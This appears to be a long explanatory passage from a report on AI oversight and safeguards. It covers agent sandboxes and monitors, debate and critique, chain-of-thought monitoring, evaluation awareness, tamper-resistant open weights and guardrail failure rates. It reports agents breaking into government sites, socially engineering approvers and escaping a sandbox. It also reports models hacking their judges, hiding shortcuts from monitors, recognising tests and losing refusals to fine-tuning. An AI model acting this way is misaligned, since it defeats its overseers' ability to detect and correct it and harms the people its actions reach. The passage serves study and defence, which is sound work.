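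Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal. It has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the company also moved some tests to offline copies and heavily restricted its web tools. OpenAI confirmed in September that its own agents had meddled with US government websites. The US government now requires AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

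### What limits on agents cost

Limiting an agent's permissions protects against both attackers and the agent's own errors, because an agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. David C recommends a simple rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An email assistant that opened a stranger's message would lose the ability to send, delete or search private files. It could still summarise the message, but it couldn't check the user's calendar and reply with a free date, which is the sort of job people want an assistant for.

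In theory, a monitor can fully enforce a list of forbidden actions if it sees every action and can stop it. OpenAI's agents broke that condition by acting through another service, so developers also have to restrict what each connected service can do.

A sandbox lets an agent work freely inside a closed space. Anthropic asks outside testers to allow no connection except the one to the model itself, to check this before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. These precautions take engineers' time, and an agent that books travel or researches current prices can't do its job offline. Sandboxes can also have undiscovered flaws. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 use such a flaw to read files beyond its environment, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident.

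Human approval slows agents down the most. If an agent takes 200 actions on a task and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, the task requires 100 minutes of human attention. Checking only the five most consequential actions would take two and a half minutes, but a program or a person would first have to identify them.

The person overseeing an agent can also make the wrong decision. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert, and Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms. An agent may also pressure the person. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported by Liu and Gold for CNN, agents used social engineering on a human approver while carrying out a task nobody had authorized.

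People may also respond too late. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent that acts every five seconds would take 360 actions in that time. OpenAI is therefore working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases, which would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

Making actions reversible slows an agent down much less. An email program can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes and keep deleted ones in a bin, and a coding agent can work on a copy of the code until someone accepts the changes. These measures require some storage and a short delay. They work well for changes within a system the developer controls, but help little once something has left that system. The malicious package from Anthropic's test was online for only about an hour, and taking it down could not undo the 15 installations.

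## Supervising models that are more capable than their supervisors

Scalable oversight is research on how to judge an AI system's work when the judge, whether a person or another model, is less capable than the system. A person approving an agent's actions can check a two-line email at a glance, but checking a 5,000-line program or a plan for a laboratory experiment may take days, and the person may still miss a serious flaw.

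Training needs a judge as well, since reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answer that a judge scores highly. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, separates what the score measures from what the developer wants. Suppose the model is right with probability *a*, and the judge accepts right answers with probability *t* and wrong ones with probability *f*. Then

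share of answers accepted = a × t + (1 − a) × f

Training increases this share by raising *a*, which means better work, or *f*, which means more convincing mistakes. The developer can't tell which from the score alone. A reward that differs from what the developer wants is misspecified, and a model that learns to exploit the difference is reward hacking.

### A model that learned to win over its judge

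Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, watched this happen at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. The problems had known answers, but the researchers kept these out of the training and used them only to measure its effects. Each round went like this:

1. The model wrote a solution ending in a final answer.
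2. The judge read the solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right.
3. The share of favourable votes became the reward, so six votes out of eight earned 0.75.
4. Training made solutions like the high-scoring ones more likely.

At first the model got better at mathematics, reaching about 73% accuracy on new problems. Then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, because the model had started to add commentary impersonating the judge to its solutions. This commentary appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. On a task with no answer key, a developer would have seen only the rising reward and wouldn't have known when to stop training.

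Learning to cheat on tasks can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Hubinger (2025) and co-authors at Anthropic and Redwood Research gave a model information about reward hacking and then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. As expected, the model learned to cheat on the tasks. It also began to cooperate with malicious actors and reason about harmful goals, and it attempted sabotage when it worked as a coding agent. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts restored good behaviour in chat tests, but the misbehaviour persisted on agentic tasks.

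The security company Gray Swan measured how often AI agents take a shortcut to a high score instead of doing a task as intended, and found large differences among the newest models. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate of the 20 models, at 62.8%, according to the French article *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*. This range suggests that developers can do a lot about the shortcuts they know how to detect, but a test like this can't count shortcuts that its designers would fail to recognise.

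### What a better judge can fix

A stronger judge, or several judges together, can still accept wrong answers. Zhou tested both approaches on small Qwen models that answered school mathematics problems without writing out their reasoning, which kept their accuracy low. When one model judged its own answers and trained on the verdicts, the share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was right stayed at about 20%. Larger judges and judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training than before. When Zhou required judges from three families to agree, they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers because they shared a weakness, as layered classifiers can.

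A change of procedure worked far better. Zhou had the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, and the share of wrong answers it accepted dropped from 72% to 1.2%. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so

f ≤ 1 − (judge's own success rate)

This judge could solve about 93% of the relevant problems, which put the limit at 7%. If it could solve only 10% of them, the limit would be 90%, and the judge would reject roughly nine in ten correct answers because it couldn't reproduce them. The method therefore protects best where the judge could have done the work itself, and scalable oversight has to deal with cases where it couldn't.

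The danger also depends on how often the model is wrong, because the gap between the acceptance rate and the true accuracy can't exceed the error rate, 1 − *a*. When a model of the same size wrote out its reasoning and started from an accuracy of 84%, the gap was less than nine percentage points. Tasks that models often fail leave much more room for hacking.

### Asking a second model for criticism

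A judge who can't find a flaw may still be able to confirm it once someone else points it out. If a critic says a program crashes on an empty list, the judge only has to run it on one. In AI-assisted critique, one model answers, another model or a second copy of the first looks for errors, and the judge checks the criticism before deciding.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. In the comparison condition, the stronger model defended its own answer without a critic. The paper scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

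| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

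Where the critic helped, judges endorsed 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect answers. This kind of improvement is more valuable for training, because endorsing a bad answer teaches the model to produce more like it. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked the answers much less often after receiving a critique, and took its objections as evidence. Elasky and colleagues conclude that critique helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge verifies the critic's claims. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule, but a developer could test both conditions before relying on a critic.

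People can make the same mistake as those judges. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that human fact-checkers at Google DeepMind did much better when an AI system supplied evidence. Showing them the system's reasoning and confidence as well could make them trust it too much and lower their accuracy.

### Debate

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue against each other before a judge, and each is rewarded for winning. The method relies on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly, which would make honest argument the best strategy even when the judge knows less than the debaters. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) gives this some support. Models were most persuasive to judges when they defended positions they already held, though they could produce more elaborate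 and higher-quality arguments for the opposite side.

Kenton and colleagues repeated their mathematics experiment with a critic whose reward was one minus the solver's. The same model learned both roles. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for training on the true answers. Debate recovered 45% of the difference, or about two percentage points. The bigger benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, instead of collapsing.

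But the critic could hack the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. They think debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. They instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the solver losing, and it learned to quibble over the wording of problems.

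When the researchers weakened the judge by cutting its reasoning, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to its level with the normal judge. The experiment covers only mathematics, where each answer is either right or wrong. A judge of a policy memo has much less to check an argument against.

Debate has also helped human judges, though their initial accuracy was low. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The debate corrected many false beliefs, but people still did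 only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Hearing one model argue for one answer didn't help. The best method for groups, weighted voting, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit to people carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

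Debate has a theoretical weakness too. A dishonest debater can break an easy problem into many hard ones, so that the opponent knows there is an error but can't locate it. Shah and Farquhar's team developed a version in which the opponent assigns each claim a probability. The dishonest debater then has to say which probability is unreasonable, and its own confusing argument makes that hard. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger relative to its supervisor.

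### Training on a weaker model's labels

Weak-to-strong training accepts that the supervisor will make mistakes and asks whether the stronger model can learn the task anyway. Researchers usually test it as follows:

1. They train a small model on correct labels, for example on which programs work.
2. The small model labels new examples, getting some of them wrong.
3. A larger model trains on those imperfect labels.
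4. The researchers compare it with a copy that trained on correct labels.

Researchers often report the result as the share of the gap recovered. If the small model scores 60%, the larger one scores 72% after learning from it, and the copy trained with correct labels scores 80%, the method has recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 60%. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Collin Burns and others as evidence that weak supervision can, in principle, bring out a strong model's abilities. The larger model may have learned what a working program looks like during earlier training, in which case the labels only have to indicate that the developer wants working programs.

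This works best when the supervisor's errors are random, because the larger model can't predict them and so learns the pattern behind the correct labels. If the small model instead approves every program with confident comments, the larger one can learn to do the same. The judges in the experiments by Zhou and by Kenton and colleagues made systematic errors of this kind. Human errors may be especially easy to imitate, since models learn from huge amounts of human writing. Step 4 also needs correct labels, which a developer wouldn't have for work that nobody can check.

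Developers can also reduce the incentive to cheat without improving the judge. Shah and Farquhar describe a method called MONA, in which the overseer rewards each step of a long plan according to how promising it looks, and the agent gets no reward for the eventual outcome. The agent then gains nothing from a trick that would benefit it ten steps later, even if the overseer would never have noticed the trick. But it also has little reason to pursue a good plan whose benefits the overseer can't foresee.

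### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning step by step, in a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A weaker supervisor can often use this reasoning to catch cheating, because a stated plan to cheat is easier to recognise than a cheat in finished work. The OpenAI study *CoT Monitoring* found that GPT-4o could catch the stronger o3-mini reward hacking in coding tasks by reading its reasoning, and that this could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

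A model's written reasoning doesn't always show how it reached its answer. Shah and Farquhar argue that this happens mostly on easy tasks, which the model could do without writing anything down. On a hard task, the model needs the text as working space, so the text should contain information about what it is doing. Models can sometimes evade monitors that read their reasoning, but they usually perform somewhat worse on hard tasks when they do. The argument would also fail for a future model that could reason at length without writing.

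Training can destroy this source of evidence. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. In the OpenAI study, adding the monitor to the reward at first produced more capable and better aligned agents. Under enough optimisation pressure, however, models learned to hide their intent, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

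In October 2026, Google described a case where this pressure arose accidentally. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

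Signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. If those signs are proportional to the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and those the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

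Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors, but this takes careful engineering. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that accidentally training against a model's chain of thought gives a false picture of how well aligned current models are, because misleading reasoning may make bad behaviour look unintentional. Later models that learn from the reasoning of earlier ones could also learn to reason misleadingly. Redwood adds that Anthropic doesn't currently rely much on readable reasoning for the claims in its risk report.

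OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that the company's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as running the models it monitors. Monitoring uses this much compute even though the system is a cascade, like Anthropic's newer classifiers. Detectors that use little compute flag activity, and only flagged activity reaches the AI investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and reasoning.

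OpenAI says the compute overhead of its safety monitoring varies substantially between workloads. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company has not disclosed how much of its computing it monitors, so the 20% estimate can't be converted into a share of its total spending.

### When a model recognises a test

Developers decide whether supervision has worked by testing the finished model. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can make those tests misleading. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests, misbehaves at rate *m*₁ when it does, and at rate *m*₂ when it doesn't. The test will report

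r × m₁ + (1 − r) × m₂

If a model never misbehaves in tests it recognises but misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise, and it recognises half the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 2.5%. A successor that behaves the same way but recognises 80% of the tests will have a measured rate of 1%. It will look more than twice as safe, although both models would misbehave 5% of the time in real use if they believed it was real.

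Models can also behave worse when they recognise a test. Shah and Farquhar report that Gemini models sometimes did so because they treated it as a test of strategic ability. Developers therefore can't correct for test awareness by raising or lowering every score by a fixed amount.

Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's report on the model found much more evaluation awareness than before, with mixed evidence on how much it affected the results. He quotes the model's reason for not sabotaging a compiler: "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The model made the right choice, but that reason would be weaker if it expected nobody to find out.

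Estimating *r* is difficult because researchers often look for signs of awareness in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI calls reasoning about graders or oversight outside the task "metagaming", and found that it increased across alignment tests, capability tests and games. It warns that models may not keep expressing such thoughts in readable words. If a developer has accidentally trained the model to leave things out of its written reasoning, a drop in mentions of testing could mean either that the model recognises fewer tests or that it has stopped writing about them.

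More realistic tests can reduce the problem. Shah and Farquhar's team builds "honeypots", which give a model a chance to commit sabotage. The team bases them on real situations from the model's deployment, so that the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. The team expects honeypots to catch early schemers but probably not very competent ones.

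## Safeguards when the model's weights are public or stolen

Classifiers, monitors and account checks work only because the developer runs the model and every request has to pass through them. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model themselves. They can leave out the classifiers, which are separate programs, and the developer can't see their requests. The only safeguards left are those trained into the weights.

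The developer can't take the model back either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because existing copies would have kept working.

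A thief who copies a closed model's weights has the same freedom and may get a more dangerous model. A company that relies on classifiers can leave hazardous knowledge in the model, and sometimes wants to. For example, the life scientists Anthropic has verified need a model that knows biology well. A thief could run the stolen model without the classifiers and use that knowledge.

### Why a little fine-tuning undoes safety training

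Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. Companies use it to adapt a model to legal documents or customer service, but it can also remove the model's refusals. A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. Safety training mostly changes whether the model uses that knowledge when someone asks. An attacker therefore only has to make the model willing to answer, which takes far fewer examples than teaching it chemistry would. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals by accident.

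Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, since a compliant model that has lost its knowledge is of little use to an attacker. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Most of the models had no more than 8 billion parameters, but in a smaller trial a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93.

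### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never learned something, fine-tuning has to teach it from the beginning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They filtered the data in two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the pretraining data.
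2. A small classifier read the rest and removed the documents that seemed to contain hazardous biology.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms.

The researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions on harmless topics related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they also used versions that made guessing harder. On questions where the models could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

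They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of material that had been filtered out, in 10,000 steps (each step adjusts the weights once). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text restored none of the knowledge.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack would cost about $50 in computing. The data may cost more. O'Brien and colleagues note that the harmless questions and documents they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and that dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But only one person has to carry out the attack, because anyone can copy the resulting model.

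Removing data from a model's training set doesn't stop someone who has the weights if the data is public, because they can fine-tune the model on it. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in protein sequences. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost ability, and doing so cost at most about $80 for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

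Filtering can also be more precise. A history article may contain two sentences about surgery, and removing the whole article wastes the rest. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about one thirtieth. After refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, even though it had learned less medicine.

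Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge that appears in few documents, but less well for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Hacking knowledge is difficult to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues also cite a study that found the filtering used for gpt-oss ineffective, and note that developers publish too little detail for anyone to work out why.

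A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, their filtered models answered questions about it well. This matters less if the information is easy to find, because a person who can find the abstract can also read it.

### Removing knowledge afterwards

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, which is much cheaper than training a new one. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works on the model's activations. If *h*(x) stands for the activations that a text x produces at some layer, and *h*₀(x) for those in the original model, RMU adjusts the weights to make both of these small:

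‖h(x) − u‖² for dangerous text, and ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² for harmless text

Here *u* is a fixed random vector. Dangerous text therefore produces something close to noise, while the model processes other text much as before. A related method, circuit breaking, pushes the activations for dangerous text away from their original direction. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking reduced general ability only a little and did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions, but fine-tuning quickly undid it, even when the training data was ordinary encyclopedia articles.

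Circuit breaking and filtering complement each other. Filtering alone could not stop a model from using a dangerous passage in the prompt, but adding circuit breaking did. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

Other unlearning methods have failed in the same way. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU had suppressed. RMU had probably left the knowledge in the weights and only blocked access to it.

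A developer can check for this by splitting up the facts. Suppose a model appears to have forgotten 100 unrelated facts. The developer retrains it on 50 of them and asks about the other 50. If it now knows those too, it can't have learned them from the retraining, so it never lost them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports recovery rates above 88% for leading unlearning methods. It attributes this to the methods concentrating their changes in the most prominent patterns in a model's activations, where retraining easily reverses them. Models recovered markedly less when the method also altered the less prominent patterns.

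Passing such a test does not prove that the knowledge has been removed, because a different attack might still recover it.

Removing all the dangerous facts from a model might not remove the skill. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes knowledge, such as the steps of a particular chemical synthesis, from capabilities that draw on many pieces of knowledge at once. A model that can program may still be able to work out a new exploit after every known one has been removed, and removing its programming ability too would ruin it for legitimate users. Removal can also create new hazards, because a model without knowledge of security flaws may fail to notice them in the code it writes. Casper and colleagues list a similar open question about filtering, which is whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless training data.

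Some researchers try to make removal cleaner by deciding in advance where the model will store the dangerous knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reserves some of the parameters for a dangerous subject, directs what the model learns about it there, and sets those parameters to zero after training. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this removed knowledge of biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering the training data caused. What the model learned from unlabelled dangerous text also tended to end up in the reserved parameters, so the method can tolerate some labelling mistakes. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that contain many sections called "experts", only a few of which are active for each token. It moves hazardous knowledge into experts that the developer can remove. The developer could then publish the reduced model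 and keep the full one for trusted users.

### Training for resistance to tampering

Tamper-resistant training anticipates the attack. The developer simulates fine-tuning by an attacker during training and adjusts the weights so that the attack achieves less. In outline, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

L_general(θ) − λ × average over attacks A of L_harmful(A(θ))

*L* is the model's error on a kind of task, *A*(θ) is the set of weights an attacker would have after attack *A*, and λ sets how much resistance counts relative to general ability. This is adversarial training against changes to the weights instead of the prompt. Both forms are limited because the developer can train only against simulated attacks.

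The best-known version, TAR, lowered the worst harmfulness score of a Llama model by only 0.12 in tests by Hossain and colleagues, leaving it still high. The model's score on the general knowledge test fell from about 45% to 18% before anyone attacked it. About 8 points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues also themselves applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving general ability. When they tuned a defence called Booster against a much weaker attack, it cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but it made almost no difference against the strong attack. Such a defence might help against accidents, but not against someone who can train the model for longer.

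According to Casper and colleagues, papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but independent testers have usually broken defences added after pretraining within several hundred fine-tuning steps.

### Suppressing knowledge while the model learns

Casper and colleagues suggested that resistance might last longer if developers built it in during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried this in November 2026. They first filtered medical documents out of the data. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

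ordinary: θ ← θ − η∇L(kept text)
suppression: θ ← θ + cη∇L(removed text)

where ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, η is the step size, and *c* sets the strength of the suppression.

They measured how many tokens of medical papers an attacker would need to train each model on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results for models with about a billion parameters. A rise in error means a loss of ability.

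| Method | Fine-tuning needed (million tokens) | Change in error on general text | Change in error on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 | −0.02 | +0.44 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 | +0.06 | +1.13 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 | +0.06 | +1.01 |
| Filtering documents with suppression | 2.09 | +0.01 | +0.59 |

Suppression took about 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo as filtering alone. It reduced performance in biology, the nearest subject the researchers wanted to keep, slightly more than filtering alone did. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so it may grow with size. But 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's training data. On medical exam questions, the advantage over token filtering also disappeared by the end of a longer attack. The figures can't be compared directly with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*,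 which tested larger models on answering questions instead of predicting text.

### The case for open weights

Most of the experiments in this section depended on access to weights. Outsiders can't freely fine-tune a closed model or examine its activations, so they must rely on the company's account of how deep its safeguards go. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best available. O'Brien and colleagues published their models trained on filtered data so that others could study how a model that never learned something differs from one trained to suppress it. Open weights also let a hospital or security company keep its data on its own machines, and the supplier can't change the model or shut it down.

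The harm from a release depends on what people could do without it. If a comparable open model is already available, or closed models are easy to jailbreak, one more release adds little harm. This argument is weaker for a model clearly more capable than any other open model. Casper and colleagues say it remains unclear how much risk open models add overall. But modified open image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children.

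Developers could learn more about a model before irreversibly making its weights public. They could release it to a limited group first, or keep some of its layers on their own servers, though attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Few developers report taking such precautions. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten widely downloaded families of text models released in 2025. Six families' documentation mentioned filtering or otherwise curating data for safety, but only the gpt-oss documentation reported tests of the effects of tampering. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release, though some developers may have used these methods without saying so.

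### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models are now a few months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

The gap is somewhat wider for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open model at hacking tasks. AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability today, its classifiers may therefore delay wider access to that ability by only about half a year, unless open-model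 developers find a way to leave it out.

Anyone can download the strongest open models, but they are too large to run on home computers. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that one recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips. Models that fit on a single server score noticeably lower. A criminal group could still rent the hardware to run the strongest models, or buy access from a company that hosts them without filters.

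## Measuring how often a guardrail fails

Developers usually judge a guardrail by testing it and counting the failures, but a test without failures proves much less than people tend to assume.

### What a clean test can show

Suppose a guardrail fails on a share *p* of requests, and a tester tries *n* requests drawn at random from real traffic. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually look for the rate that would produce a clean test only 5% of the time:

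(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n

If a guardrail passes *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. The bound comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, using the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. After 3,000 clean trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. A bound of one in a million takes about three million clean trials. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the same claim would then take about 4.7 million trials.

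If testing shows only that a guardrail fails at most once in a million uses, a service with 100 million uses a day could have up to 100 failures daily. The true rate may be far lower, but lowering that upper bound to one failure a day would take 300 million trials without a failure, as many as the service handles in three days.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the tester notices every failure. A tester may learn little more from fifty rewordings of one question than from the question itself.

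### Why the bound doesn't cover attackers

If each attempt to get past a guardrail has a one-in-1,000 chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. With 3,000 attempts, the chance is about 95%. A test with 3,000 trials and no failures therefore can't rule out a guardrail that fails against nearly everyone who tries 3,000 times. Attackers also don't choose requests at random from ordinary traffic, and an adaptive attacker may need far fewer attempts.

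An attacker can sometimes get a harmful answer just by repeating a request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely token at every step, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random variation, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A commercial service could suspend an account long before its 10,000th attempt, but these models had no such protection.

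Small changes in wording mattered even more. Llama had about a one-in-8-million chance of answering a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When another model reworded the question 25 times, in ways not designed to attack Llama, the most effective version had a 28% chance of getting an answer. A tester who had tried only the original wording would have greatly underestimated the risk.

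### Estimating rare failures from smaller samples

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples with a standard statistical method called importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a vector to its activations that makes refusals less likely. They then sample answers from the copy, which gives harmful answers often, and correct for having sampled the wrong model. If the original writes an answer *x* with probability *p*(x) and the copy writes it with probability *q*(x), the estimated failure rate from *k* samples is

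(1/k) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the harmful answers

Suppose only one harmful answer is possible, and the original writes it once in 100,000 samples and the copy once in ten. It should appear about 50 times in 500 samples from the copy. Each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure, so the estimate is 50/10,000 divided by 500, or one in 100,000. Five hundred samples from the original would almost certainly contain no failures.

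In the experiments, this method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. But it requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering. The estimate can also be too low if the original model fails in ways that the unsafe copy rarely does.

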